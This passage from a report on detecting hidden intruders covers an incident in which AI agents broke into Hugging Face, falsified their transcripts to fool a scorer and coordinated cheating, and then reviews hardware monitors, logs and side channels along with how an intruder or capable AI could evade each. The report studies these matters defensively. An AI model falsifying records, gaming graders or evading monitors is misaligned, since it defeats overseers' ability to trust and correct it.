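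An intruder could forge clues like these, for example by planting OpenAI's hostname in Hugging Face's logs to put the blame on OpenAI. But to fake the whole match, it would need to write to both companies' records or control the channel over which they compared them. Control of the channel was plausible, because by 12 July the agents held several kinds of working credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. Hugging Face had shut the agents out a week before the two companies compared their findings, and nothing suggests that the agents tried to interfere. Custodians comparing records with another organisation during a takeover should still do it out-of-band, in person if possible.

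The match identified the attackers but could not fully explain their motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to cheat on the test and expected to find the benchmark's datasets and reference solutions on the company's servers (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). METR and Redwood, who could read the agents' reasoning, agreed that the agents wanted to cheat, but concluded that most cared less about stealing answers than about learning how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or other agents' work. An AI model classified the agents, and METR had little time to check the results.

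### Records that the intruders could alter

The three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for data. OpenAI gave them a copy of the message board and, eventually, about 1,300 transcripts. A transcript is the log of one agent's run, including its reasoning, its commands and their results.

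OpenAI's early selection held about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, METR drew messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about Hugging Face, it could trace only three to an agent in the selection. OpenAI traced six with a more careful search, and after a larger test it estimated that the selection covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied a much broader set of transcripts, found by searching for any ExploitGym agent that had accessed the message board during the incident.

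METR repeated the test on 100 random messages from the broader set. It traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six to an agent but not to a specific action, and it could not trace one. (Its table of these results adds up to 101, so one of the figures must be slightly off.) METR concluded that the agents in its set had written well over 95% of the messages.

The arithmetic supports this. If agents outside the set had written 5% of the messages, a random sample of 100 would contain one or none of theirs with probability

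0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.037

or about 4%. So the true share is probably below 5%. The test was cheap, and it had already exposed the first selection as badly incomplete.

In some cases, one record made up for a gap in another. When an agent's working environment reset, the latest part of its transcript could disappear, along with the agent's memory of it. Two of the sampled messages came from such a lost stretch but survived because they were on the board. The same agent had sent both. It later came across messages under its own name and noted that it did not remember sending them.

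However, the sample could include only messages that were still on the board when OpenAI copied it on 20 July, so it could not reveal deletions. By then agents had held administrator credentials for Artifactory for a week, and on 19 July they had gained control of the wider system on which it ran. METR searched its transcripts for attempts to delete or edit messages. It found some attempts but no successes, and thought the agents had little reason to try harder. But its transcripts stopped on 13 July, so they could not show what agents did to the board in the following week. METR judged serious alteration unlikely but said it could not rule it out. It would help to pick 100 messages that the transcripts show an agent posting and check whether all of them are still on the board, at least for the period up to 13 July.

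The transcripts were not fully reliable either. At least 96, or about 7%, had entries that misreported what the agent had done. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, so they worked together on ways to falsify them. Every falsified entry that METR found was a small and obvious trial. METR found no case in which an agent had used a series of false entries to achieve something or had rewritten the earlier part of its transcript.

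OpenAI wrote in its own report, published the same day as METR's, that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. OpenAI may have meant logs other than the transcripts it gave METR. But METR guessed that a grading model would have read transcripts like those, and it gives an example of a false result in one of them. Unless OpenAI's monitors use a separate record, its statement is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, which is more specific.

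METR had nearly missed the falsified entries as well. An earlier search for deception, on the smaller set of transcripts, had not found them. METR found them only on the third visit, after following up other results and running a search designed to detect tampering. Even that search missed known cases, including false entries by the agent that had founded the message board.

Many of these cases were recognisable because the agents said in their reasoning that they were about to try a falsification, and celebrated when it worked. METR looked for agents that had doctored their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none, apparently because the agents did not expect the scorer to read it. The false entries were therefore accompanied by truthful explanations of them. An AI that was hiding from people, and knew that they read its reasoning, would have no reason to leave such explanations.

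### An analyst from the same family as the intruders

Many of the transcripts contained millions of words or word fragments, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI.

METR writes that it was "not robust to the possibility that these agents were deceptive", and that reading about collusion might have encouraged the model to collude. It did not catch the model lying, but it was not confident that it would have noticed.

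Ordinary mistakes were easier to find. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and that agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

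Such leniency matters in a search for tampering, because a model that excuses the intruder's conduct will repeat the error if it is run again. A model from another developer would be less likely to make the same mistake. Hugging Face had shown that a freely available model could do useful forensic work, although on a much smaller log. Repeating even part of METR's search with such a model would have been worthwhile.

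METR used people and outside checks where it could. The investigators read selected passages themselves and interviewed OpenAI researchers. They had to estimate when each action happened, so they asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions and found their estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. Spot checks like this are better at catching honest errors than deliberate deception.

### Would large-scale tampering have left smaller traces?

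METR could not rule out that some agent had tampered so well that its transcript showed no sign of it, but argued that this was unlikely. The falsified entries it had found were crude trials. If agents had been working towards tampering that erases its own traces, METR would have expected to see some cases of intermediate severity, and it saw none.

The history of the incident supports this argument. The agents improved their methods in steps over several days and shared each step on the board. Nearly a hundred agents tried out the results. Some experiments failed badly enough to end an agent's run. A group that works this publicly, and by trial and error, would probably leave some trace of the stages between crude tests and perfect concealment.

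METR's failure to find intermediate cases is stronger evidence against large-scale tampering if its search was likely to catch them. Suppose large-scale tampering would have left five such cases in the transcripts, and the search had an independent 50% chance of catching each one. It would miss all five about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Finding none would then have a likelihood ratio of about 0.03 and would lower a 10% prior probability of large-scale tampering to about 0.35%.

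But the five chances may not be independent. METR thinks its search missed known cases mostly because the tampering was too complex for GPT-5.6 Sol to follow. More advanced tampering would presumably be even harder to follow, and the model might miss all five cases for the same reason. If the chance of that is 50%, the likelihood ratio is at least 0.5, and the suspicion falls only to about 5%.

Three other things could explain the gap. The intermediate cases might lie outside the period that METR studied, since the agents went furthest into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. An agent that learned to rewrite old log entries could also have removed the evidence of its earlier attempts. And a more capable AI might work out its method on a machine that nobody was recording before using it on one where its actions were logged.

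METR's conclusion still seems right for these agents over these few days. They tried to fool a scorer, boasted to each other about their progress and showed little sign of trying to deceive people. The argument would be much weaker for the intruder the custodians worry about. Investigators could strengthen it with a *positive control*, a test in which a monitor is given something it should flag. They could plant falsified entries of intermediate severity in copies of the transcripts and count how many the search finds, which would replace the invented 50% with a measured figure.

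### A phone, a mail log and half a second

Human intruders have left similar clues. In late 2020, staff at FireEye, an American security company, noticed that an employee's account had a second phone registered for approving logins. They asked the employee, who had not registered it. Their investigation led to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds.

The intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, had broken into the system on which SolarWinds compiled Orion. They inserted a backdoor during compilation, much as Thompson had done with the Unix login program, so the source code that SolarWinds' developers saw was clean. The company signed the compromised updates with its genuine key, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The backdoor stayed idle for up to two weeks after installation and disguised its messages as Orion's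 normal traffic. For about nine months, neither the signatures nor the security products on customers' networks exposed it.

FireEye's computers recorded the phone registration correctly and it looked like any other, so only the employee could tell FireEye that it was false. Asking the employee worked because the intruders could not change what the employee remembered. If FireEye had asked by email, an intruder who controlled the mailbox could have replied that the phone was new.

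In June 2023 an alert at the US State Department exposed an intrusion into Microsoft's email service. A Chinese hacking group had obtained a Microsoft signing key and was using it to forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. Microsoft's systems accepted the tokens as genuine. The group read the mail of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations.

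The State Department's security staff had written their own rule to flag unusual access in a log that recorded each time a program opened an item in a mailbox. Microsoft supplied that log only to customers who paid for a premium licence, so many of the other victims could not have written such a rule. Microsoft later made the log more widely available. The group could forge a login but apparently could not change the log, which accurately recorded what the forged login did. Like the signed reports that servers produce about their own software, the tokens could be trusted only as long as a key stayed secret. A US government review board found in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

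The third discovery began in March 2024, when Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, was measuring the performance of a database on a test version of Debian, a form of Linux. He noticed that remote login attempts were using more processor time than they should and took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He also remembered some odd error messages from a few weeks earlier. He traced the problem to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include.

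Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years as a helpful volunteer on XZ and gained enough trust to publish new versions. Two of those versions contained a backdoor that would let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines. Jia Tan disguised part of it as test data and put another part only in the packaged release, so that people reading the public source code would not see it. When Freund found the backdoor, about five weeks after the first bad release, it had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few of the stable versions that most servers run.

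### What the clues had in common

In each case, investigators compared something the intruder had touched with something it had not.

| Case | Clue | What people compared it with | What could have hidden it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Stolen credentials and a storage account | Another company's findings | Separate accounts and credentials for each target, or control of both companies' records |
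| SolarWinds | An unfamiliar phone | An employee's memory | A way in that needed no new phone, or a forged reply from the employee |
| Microsoft email | Unusual access to mailboxes | The normal pattern of access | Imitating that pattern, or control of the log |
| XZ | A half-second delay | The usual login time | More efficient code |

The clues were also by-products of things the intruders needed to do. They had to get past the login, open the mail, store the stolen files and run extra code. An intruder can easily fake a status page that shows "all clear", but it gets nothing from the intrusion if it stops doing these things. The custodians therefore have reason to look for the effects of an intruder's work rather than for its presence.

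None of the clues was conclusive at first, since employees do buy new phones and software often slows down after an update. Somebody had to decide that the clue was worth investigating, and others had missed similar clues. The US Justice Department noticed suspicious traffic from an Orion server about six months before FireEye's discovery. It brought in outside experts, including FireEye's own investigators, but nobody recognised the backdoor. OpenAI's responders likewise saw the message board on 27 June without recognising its significance.

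The last column of the table is discouraging if the intruder is a capable AI, because most of the entries describe extra care rather than new abilities. An AI that can run thousands of copies of itself has the capacity to take that care. The agents at OpenAI didn't take it because they had no strong inclination to hide from people. Controlling both companies' records would be much harder, but a takeover of many networks would include that control.

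### The intrusions nobody found

These four cases are known because somebody noticed something. It would be a mistake to conclude that hidden intruders usually leave a clue.

Suppose there are 100 hidden intrusions, of which 30 leave a noticeable trace. People discover 20 of those 30 and, by luck, one of the other 70. A historian who studies the 21 known cases will find that 20 of them, or 95%, left a trace, although only 30% of all the intrusions did. To see the error, the historian would need to know about the other 79, which nobody has discovered.

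The same bias affects how long intrusions seem to last, because an average of known durations leaves out every intrusion that is still running. The XZ backdoor went undetected for about five weeks, and SolarWinds' malicious updates for about nine months. Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges while their operators saw normal readings, spread for at least a year before a security firm identified it.

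One can sometimes estimate what a search has missed. Ecologists count fish by catching some, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch, and the same method works on falsified transcripts. Suppose that GPT-5.6 Sol flags 96 transcripts and an unrelated model flags 80, with 64 on both lists. The second model has then found two-thirds of the first model's cases (64 of 96). If it found the same proportion of all cases, its 80 must be two-thirds of the total, which gives 120:

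total ≈ (96 × 80) / 64 = 120

The two lists together contain 112 different transcripts, so about eight are missing from both. This estimate assumes that every case is equally easy to find and that the models make mistakes independently. In practice, both models tend to miss the best-hidden cases, so the estimate is usually too low, and it excludes any tampering that neither model could detect.

The bias affects the custodians' starting probability of a takeover. Nobody has recorded a hostile AI taking over the world's networks, which is good evidence against a takeover that would have caused visible damage. It is much weaker evidence against one that is still hidden, because there would be no record of it whether or not it had happened.

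## What can separate monitoring hardware see?

Investigators of past intrusions were often lucky to have evidence that the intruder had not touched. A separate monitoring device is meant to supply such evidence by design. It has its own processor, memory and connection to the people who read its reports. An intruder that takes over the *host*, the computer under observation, can rewrite every program that runs there, but the monitor's program runs on the separate device and keeps working. The intruder may still influence what the monitor sees, to an extent that depends on the design.

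### A card that reads the host's memory

Petroni, Fraser and colleagues (2004), in *Copilot*, built a plug-in card that checks a Linux computer for rootkits. Many devices inside a computer, such as network cards, can read its main memory without help from the processor. Copilot uses this ability to inspect the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. Every 30 seconds, the card does the following:

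1. It copies the kernel's code from the host's memory, along with the system call table, a list of addresses where the kernel finds the code for each service that programs can request.
2. It computes a hash of each piece.
3. It compares these hashes with its *baseline*, the values it stored when the administrators believed the host was clean.
4. It reports any difference over a serial cable to a separate laptop.

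Most rootkits of the time replaced addresses in the system call table, so that a request such as one for a list of files went to the rootkit's code instead of the kernel's. The card could not easily distinguish newly added code from harmless data, so Petroni and colleagues had it monitor places from which the kernel might jump to such code. The card also sends regular reports to the laptop, so if an intruder disables the card or switches off the host, the reports stop and the laptop can alert somebody.

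In tests, the card detected all 12 publicly available rootkits that the researchers installed, each within 30 seconds. A web server on the host lost 0.84% of its throughput, compared with about 13.5% when the card checked continuously. But the people who wrote those rootkits had no such card to evade. The card checked only one of the kernel's many tables of this kind, and the researchers admit that this left openings for a clever rootkit.

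An intruder could also make its changes just after a check and undo them before the next. Petroni and colleagues suggest checking at random times. Suppose the intruder needs its changes in place for three seconds per visit, and one check happens at a random moment in each 30-second period. Each visit then has a 10% chance of overlapping a check, and 50 visits have a 99.5% chance of at least one overlap (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). However, the monitoring card slowed some memory operations by nearly 10% while it was reading, so a careful intruder might notice a check starting and clean up in time.

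Some data change too fast for this method. Rootkits often tamper with the kernel's list of running programs, which has no fixed correct value to compare it with. Unlike a program on the host, the card also cannot lock the list while reading it, so it may read the list when it is only partly updated.

The card reads memory as a long row of numbers, so it also needs a map to find the system call table among them. For the main part of the kernel, Petroni and colleagues could calculate the position by subtracting a constant from an address in the kernel's published map. For add-on modules, the card had to consult the host's *page tables*, which record where each piece of data sits in physical memory. An intruder in the kernel can edit those tables, so it might leave a clean copy of some code where the card looks and have the processor run a different copy. The card cannot read the processor's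 registers to find out which copy is in use. Petroni and colleagues thought that moving large parts of the kernel like this would be difficult, but that is less reassuring if the intruder is a capable AI.

The card also depends on how the host routes its memory reads. Petroni and colleagues relied on a PC convention that an address used by the card refers to the same place in main memory. In 2007 the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska showed that software could reprogram the memory controller on some AMD machines so that a card's reads went elsewhere. A card working properly would then hash the wrong data. Most modern computers also have a unit that controls which memory each device may read, and the operating system normally configures it.

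Related cards are now widely used. *SADRA* (2026) gives Amazon's Nitro and Nvidia's BlueField as examples of network cards that keep security functions out of the host software's control. But cloud companies manage such cards over networks, so an AI that had taken over a company's management system might control the cards too.

*RealmEye* (2026) gives up some separation for a better view. It monitors a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical one) from a protected layer of the same Arm chip. From there it can read a processor register, use it to work out where the kernel's code begins, and search for the dense run of addresses that marks the system call table, all without relying on the suspect system for locations. But its owner has to trust the chip to keep the layers apart.

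As with GhostBuster, the custodians would learn more from a mismatch on a card like Copilot's than from a match, once they had ruled out a recent software update. Their archive could supply a better baseline than a host that people only believe is clean, but they couldn't simply compare the archived copy with what is in memory, because the kernel changes parts of itself there as it starts.

### Following the processor's path

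Copilot inspects what is in memory but not what the processor does with it. Many processors can produce a compressed *execution trace*, a record of the jumps they make as they run a program. *Towards Model-based Run-time Cybersecurity* (Sachenbacher, Leucker and colleagues, 2026) outlines a monitor that uses this trace. A separate engine, which the host cannot reach, reconstructs the program's path and compares it with a model of the paths the clean program can take. Meanwhile, a buffer briefly holds back the host's output and blocks it if the engine finds a forbidden jump.

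Their example is a login service that checks a password, then a second factor such as a code from a phone, and then opens a session. An attacker sends a malformed request that looks like routine maintenance. The service enters its maintenance code and jumps from there to instructions hidden in the request. Those instructions mark the second factor as checked, alter the software's own log and open a session. The log now shows a refused maintenance request and a session with an incomplete record, which looks like a logging fault. The hardware trace shows a jump that the real program never makes and a session opened without the second check. The disagreement between the two records is further evidence of tampering.

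Sachenbacher and colleagues have built parts of this design but have not joined them, and they analyzed the attack only on paper. They also list several blind spots. The trace can lose data when its buffer overflows, and it is hard to interpret for programs that generate new code as they run. An attacker can sometimes do harm while staying on permitted paths, most simply by logging in with a stolen password and login code, which produces a normal trace. The program that runs a language model also follows much the same path whether the model is writing a poem or planning an attack, so the trace would reveal little about a hostile AI on the servers that run it, though it is more likely to show the AI breaking into other servers.

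The design assumes that the model of permitted paths came from a clean program and that the intruder cannot reconfigure the tracing. Continuous tracing is resource-intensive, so Sachenbacher and colleagues propose to use it only when software monitoring flags something suspicious. An intruder that prevents the software monitor from flagging anything would therefore never be traced. Also starting the trace at random times, on a schedule hidden from the host, would reduce this problem.

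In the version with a fixed delay, the buffer releases the output unless the engine raises an alarm, so if the engine stopped working, the buffer would release everything. It would be safer to treat silence as a warning, as Copilot's laptop does. The buffer could do this by holding output until the engine explicitly approved it, though a fault could then stop the whole system.

### When the detector is broken

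Other monitors look for suspicious patterns in *performance counters*, running totals that a chip keeps of events such as memory reads. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reports that counters on AI chips can distinguish AI training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. But an intruder who controls the software that reads the counters can make it return false values. *ShadowScope* (2025) proposes a checker on the graphics chip itself, which would read the counters independently of the main processor and compare them with a baseline from a clean run.

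Even if the readings are accurate, the detector's own circuits may be faulty. A faulty detector can raise alarms that reveal the fault, or it can miss the intruder and give no sign that anything is wrong. In *Silent Blindness*, Zeraatkar, Kamran and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in 140 designs for hardware malware detectors, which classify programs by their performance counters. In each trial, they either forced one of the detector's internal decisions to always give the same answer or flipped one bit of a stored number. They then tested the damaged detector on the same 7,400 samples as the undamaged one.

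The worst single fault in one decision-tree detector cut the share of malware it caught from 97.0% to 36.9%. In a small detector that instead adds up weighted counter readings, one flipped bit cut that share to zero. This detector had only 25 places where a fault could occur. Faults at 11 of them caused so many false alarms that operators would probably notice, but faults at 7 let much more malware through.

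Zeraatkar and colleagues use "silent" in a narrower sense, for a fault that changes both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. On average, 72.3% of the faults in tree-based detectors were silent, or 70.2% counting only the designs whose simulations finished. Most of these faults may do little harm, since they barely change the overall detection rate. But such a fault can still make the detector miss one particular kind of malware, which may be the kind the intruder uses.

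A positive control would easily catch the worst faults. If operators fed the tree-based detector ten known malware samples, and it caught or missed each one independently, a healthy detector would catch at least nine about 97% of the time. A detector with the worst fault would do so less than 0.1% of the time. A silent fault is much harder to find this way. Zeraatkar and colleagues calculate that noticing a change of 0.1 points would take more than 70,000 correctly labelled samples.

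They also tested designs in which several copies of a detector vote. Giving each copy an equal vote reduced the share of dangerous faults in 26 of 27 completed comparisons, because one bad copy could rarely change the result. Weighted voting worked less well and made matters worse in two cases. For the decision-tree detector, they predict that protecting 16 of its 115 parts would limit the worst loss from a single fault to 3.3 percentage points, down from 60.1. These results come from simulations of random damage and of deliberate attacks that cause the same faults, and nobody has yet confirmed the predictions on physical chips. An intruder that could damage several copies at once would defeat the vote.

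### Recording what leaves a data centre

A monitor can sit on the cables and record what comes out, instead of watching a processor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for such a system, intended for international agreements on AI. An inspector wants to know that a data centre is not doing undeclared work, and the owner wants to keep its secrets. Neither would trust a chip that the other supplied.

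All traffic between the AI cluster and the outside world passes through a gateway, which hashes it and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The owner keeps the traffic itself. Later, the inspector picks some hashes and demands the corresponding data. A secure facility checks whether the data match the hashes and whether the owner's declared work would have produced that data. The owner cannot substitute more innocent-looking data, because it would have a different hash.

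The inspector supplies the processor that computes the hashes, so the owner needs to know that the processor is not leaking other data. A *passive optical splitter* on the processor's outgoing line gives the owner a copy of everything it sends. The splitter divides the light in a fibre and has no processor or software to compromise. The inspector uses another splitter to check that the owner's equipment has not altered the hashes on their way out.

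The gateway also overwrites parts of the traffic where the owner could hide messages, such as arbitrary numbers in the packet headers, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries less information. Some of the new header values have to be random, and whoever chose them could use them to send messages. So each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two into a value that neither side can control.

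The inspector does not have to check every record. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspector checks k at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, this probability is about 96%. It does not depend on the amount of traffic, so the method still works for a very large data centre. However, an intruder that needed to falsify only one record in a billion would almost certainly escape detection.

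The owner could also hide messages in an AI model's answers by exploiting small variations that the checks tolerate. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per word fragment. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 fragments per second, could leak 40 million bits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte AI model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the owner controls every answer and the cluster runs at full capacity. Replaying the computation more exactly could reduce the leak. The design does not limit hidden messages coming in, and it assumes that there is no other way out, such as a radio transmitter or signals on the power line.

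Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include network taps among six possible layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, but warn that many of the technologies they discuss do not exist yet or have not been tested by serious attempts to break them.

A record of hashes prevents an intruder from changing or deleting past data undetected, but the custodians cannot use it to tell whether a data centre is compromised until somebody asks for the data behind it. METR could not rule out that OpenAI's agents had deleted messages from their board. If a tap had hashed those messages as they crossed the network and stored the hashes elsewhere, investigators could have checked whether any were missing, though they could not have recovered the text. Taps on the outside links would not have helped, because the agents' messages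 travelled inside OpenAI's network.

### One-way cables

A monitor has to send out its findings without letting an intruder in through the same cable. A *data diode* is a link whose physical construction lets data travel in only one direction. A firewall can enforce the same rule in software, but an intruder that takes over the firewall can change the rule.

Commercial data diodes can cost more than $100,000, but Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, built one from about $70 of ordinary network parts. They ran an optical fibre from the sender's transmitter to the receiver and covered the receiver's own transmitter with tape. The sender needed incoming light to start, so they used a splitter to feed some of its own light back to it.

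The receiver cannot request a resend, so any missing data is lost. With one common program, only 93.89% of 10,000 test transfers arrived intact. Almost all the losses that Story and den Besten measured with their own test program occurred because the receiving software read the data too slowly. After they limited the speed to 500 million bits per second and had a separate part of the program save the data, 10,000 transfers arrived without a loss. Their finished tool also sends everything twice and ends with a hash, which lets the receiver check whether the transfer is complete.

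What a diode protects against depends on which way it points. A diode from the suspect machine to a monitoring station stops the intruder from seeing how the station responds, but still lets the intruder send a file designed to exploit a flaw in the station's software. A diode from the station to an office network stops an intruder in the office from sending the station anything. Cautious custodians could use both.

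A diode cannot check whether the data it carries are true. Monitoring the volume of data may still help. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, recommends it because a sudden change can be a sign of malicious activity. An intruder could evade this check by sending false records at the usual rate.

### Logs that the host cannot rewrite

Evidence has to stay unaltered after it leaves the host. Write-once drives accept new entries without changing old ones, but someone has to replace them when they fill up. A remote administrator also has to retrieve the entries through the host, which may be compromised.

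*HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) stores the host's log entries on a small separate computer that plugs in by USB. Only an authenticated administrator can delete them. The host waits until the device has stored all the entries so far before starting a new program or changing a program's permissions. Entries for more routine events reach the device within 15 milliseconds. Programs on the host ran about 6.3% slower on average.

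The delay matters because an intruder can erase entries that are still waiting in the host's memory. Mishra and Sekar, in *Sealing the Window*, call this period the *tamper window*. They found that attack programs for three recent Linux flaws all gained full control within 15 milliseconds. Their software keeps the window below 10 milliseconds by sending entries to a locked-down server, but even a brief network interruption lengthens it. An intruder that controlled the network could cause such interruptions, so the custodians would do better with a device connected by a local cable.

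Both systems protect only what the host recorded before the intruder gained full control. After that, the host can write anything, and Ahmad and colleagues ignore its later entries. They also assume the host was clean to begin with. Such a log can therefore preserve traces of a break-in, but it cannot show that a machine is clean today.

A cheaper method leaves the log on the host and makes changes detectable by chaining the entries together with hashes, so that changing an old entry changes every later link. A security chip does the same with its start-up measurements. But someone with full control of the log can alter an entry and recompute all the later links, as *BioFirewall* (2026) explains about its own log. To expose this, somebody else must hold a copy of the latest link. They also need the number of entries, because a log with its end cut off still forms a valid chain. An operator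 could write both on paper every evening, which would take a minute or two and protect every entry made before then.

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a fresh secret key for each log entry and overwrites the key immediately. An intruder that arrives later cannot forge the proofs for earlier entries, because the keys no longer exist on the machine. The paper also reports that earlier logging systems lost between 31% and 98% of their records under heavy load, while the new system lost almost none. An intruder could therefore hide its work from one of the older systems by keeping the machine busy. Methods like these can show that somebody has altered the log, but they cannot restore what is missing. Ahmad and colleagues also point out that an ordinary crash can set off the same alarm.

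## What do power draw and radio emissions reveal about what a computer is doing?

Memory cards and network taps examine data that the host produces, so an intruder on the host has some influence over what they record. The host also draws a varying amount of power and gives off heat and radio noise, whatever its software reports. Engineers call such a by-product a *side channel* when it reveals what a machine is doing. An intruder that controls all the software can rewrite the logs, but it can't run a program without drawing current. The custodians could clamp a probe around the power cable or place a radio receiver beside the machine, and neither device would need to exchange data with it.

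### Why computing leaves a trace

A processor contains billions of transistors that act as switches. Flipping one charges or discharges the tiny stretch of circuit attached to it, which takes a little energy. The power that goes into all this switching is roughly:

P = α × C × V² × f

Here f is the clock frequency in ticks per second, V is the supply voltage, and C is the capacitance, which measures how much charge the circuits hold at a given voltage. The activity α is the share of the circuits that switch in an average tick. A program that multiplies large tables of numbers keeps much of the chip switching, so α is high. It falls when the program has to wait for a disk or a network. Because the voltage is squared, raising it from 10% below normal to 10% above increases the power by about half (1.1²/0.9² ≈ 1.5). The changing currents also make the wiring act as a weak aerial, so a nearby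 receiver can pick up the same rises and falls.

Software can influence most of these terms, which limits what the total can reveal. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy that an Nvidia A100, a chip for AI work, needed for a single arithmetic operation. The most energy-intensive operation they tested used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive, mainly because its number format was larger. A small number of energy-intensive operations can therefore use as much energy as many less intensive ones.

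To test how much work a cheat could hide, researchers compared pairs of runs that used the same total energy, one honest and one with extra work concealed in it. The largest concealed load was 41% of the chip's full capacity over the same period. Their worst-case calculation gives 116%, which can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The figure falls to 5.9% only if the inspector can rerun the declared work, knows the chip's clock speed and accepts several further assumptions. The custodians would therefore learn little from an ordinary electricity meter that records total consumption. They would learn more from measuring how the power changes from moment to moment.

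Clark, Ransford and Fu pointed out in 2012 that energy-saving computers leak more of this information, because their low idle power makes each burst of work stand out. A year later, in *WattsUpDoc*, Clark, Ransford and colleagues measured power at the wall socket to detect malware on a hospital machine that mixes intravenous nutrition and on a control computer for electrical substations. Their classifiers recognised malware they had been trained on with at least 94% accuracy on both devices, and unfamiliar malware with 84% accuracy on the mixer and 91% on the substation computer.

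These devices do a few repetitive jobs, so normal operation is easy to learn. The researchers also assumed that each device arrived clean, and they excluded determined, well-funded attackers who might design malware to evade the monitor. The custodians can't assume that their computers started clean, and they can't rule out such an attacker.

DARPA, the American military research agency, opened its *LADS* programme in 2015 and has since completed it. The programme aimed to confirm from a small device's emissions which software it was running, down to the individual instruction. Zajic, Prvulovic and colleagues (2021) built a DARPA-funded system that monitors computers by their radio emissions, described in *Computational Activity Monitoring by Externally Leveraging Involuntary Analog Signals (CAMELIA)*. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*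 (2026) applies the idea to checking new chips by their power traces.

### Listening to an AI agent

An AI agent carries out a task as a series of short jobs, such as searching a database, compressing files or sending an email. An attacker who hijacks the agent might add a job that copies the database to an outside server. If the attacker also controls the operating system, the extra job might not appear in any log.

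In *ClawGuard*, Gan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to detect such jobs from a laptop's radio emissions, since each kind of job has its own mixture of computing, memory traffic, disk use and waiting. They placed two receivers about 2 cm from the laptop, one tuned to a frequency they expected to reflect processor activity and the other to a frequency they expected to reflect memory activity. The malicious part of a job may be brief, so they cut each recording into half-second pieces, classified each piece and combined the results into one verdict. They had trained the classifier on labelled recordings of 16 ordinary jobs and 22 attacks.

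The detector was tested on 11,800 recordings, 1,650 of which contained attacks. It flagged every attack and 1.16% of the normal recordings. A detector that missed one attack in 500 would catch 1,650 in a row less than 4% of the time, so the miss rate on these 22 kinds of attack is probably below one in 500. The result is much weaker evidence about other kinds. In a smaller test on the same frequencies, only 83% to 86% of attacks were caught, so 100% looks like the best case.

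Gan and colleagues also surveyed frequencies from 1 MHz to 3 GHz and found that the 1.8 GHz signal, on which their classifier relied heavily, came partly from the *governor*. This is the part of the operating system that speeds the processor up when it is busy and slows it down when it is idle. An intruder with administrator rights can change the governor's settings, and so could alter part of the signal without having access to the receivers.

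The researchers recorded the attacks again at two better frequencies, 80 and 800 MHz. This time the detector caught 90.3% of the attacks, but it also flagged 30% of the background recordings as attacks. These figures are only roughly comparable with those from the first test, because they come from a single 98-minute session and only 14 kinds of attack. They are still a better guide to what the custodians could expect, since the new frequencies depend less on settings that an intruder can change.

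The prototype also relied on the host because the researchers used the laptop's own event records to find where each job started and ended in their recordings. To use such a monitor on a compromised laptop, the custodians would need to get the agent's schedule through a channel independent of the laptop.

### What a 1.16% false-alarm rate means

In the first test, 14% of the recordings contained attacks, so 93% of the alarms were real (1,650 out of about 1,768). Attacks on a working machine would be much rarer. If one job in 1,000 were an attack, the detector would flag all 100 attacks in 100,000 jobs, but it would also flag about 1,159 of the 99,900 normal jobs, so only 8% of its alarms would be real.

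An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 100/1.16, or about 86, in the first test and 90.3/30, or about 3, with the recalibrated frequencies. The table gives the probability that an alarm is real in each case.

| Jobs that are attacks | Original frequencies | Recalibrated frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 25% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.03% |

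A laptop that ran 20-second jobs all day would complete 4,320 of them and set off about 50 false alarms at the original false-alarm rate, or about 1,300 at the recalibrated rate. Gan and colleagues consider false alarms the safer kind of mistake, because the monitor seldom misses an attack. That is reasonable if an alarm only sends a technician to look at the laptop, but an alarm would be a poor basis for opening the archive.

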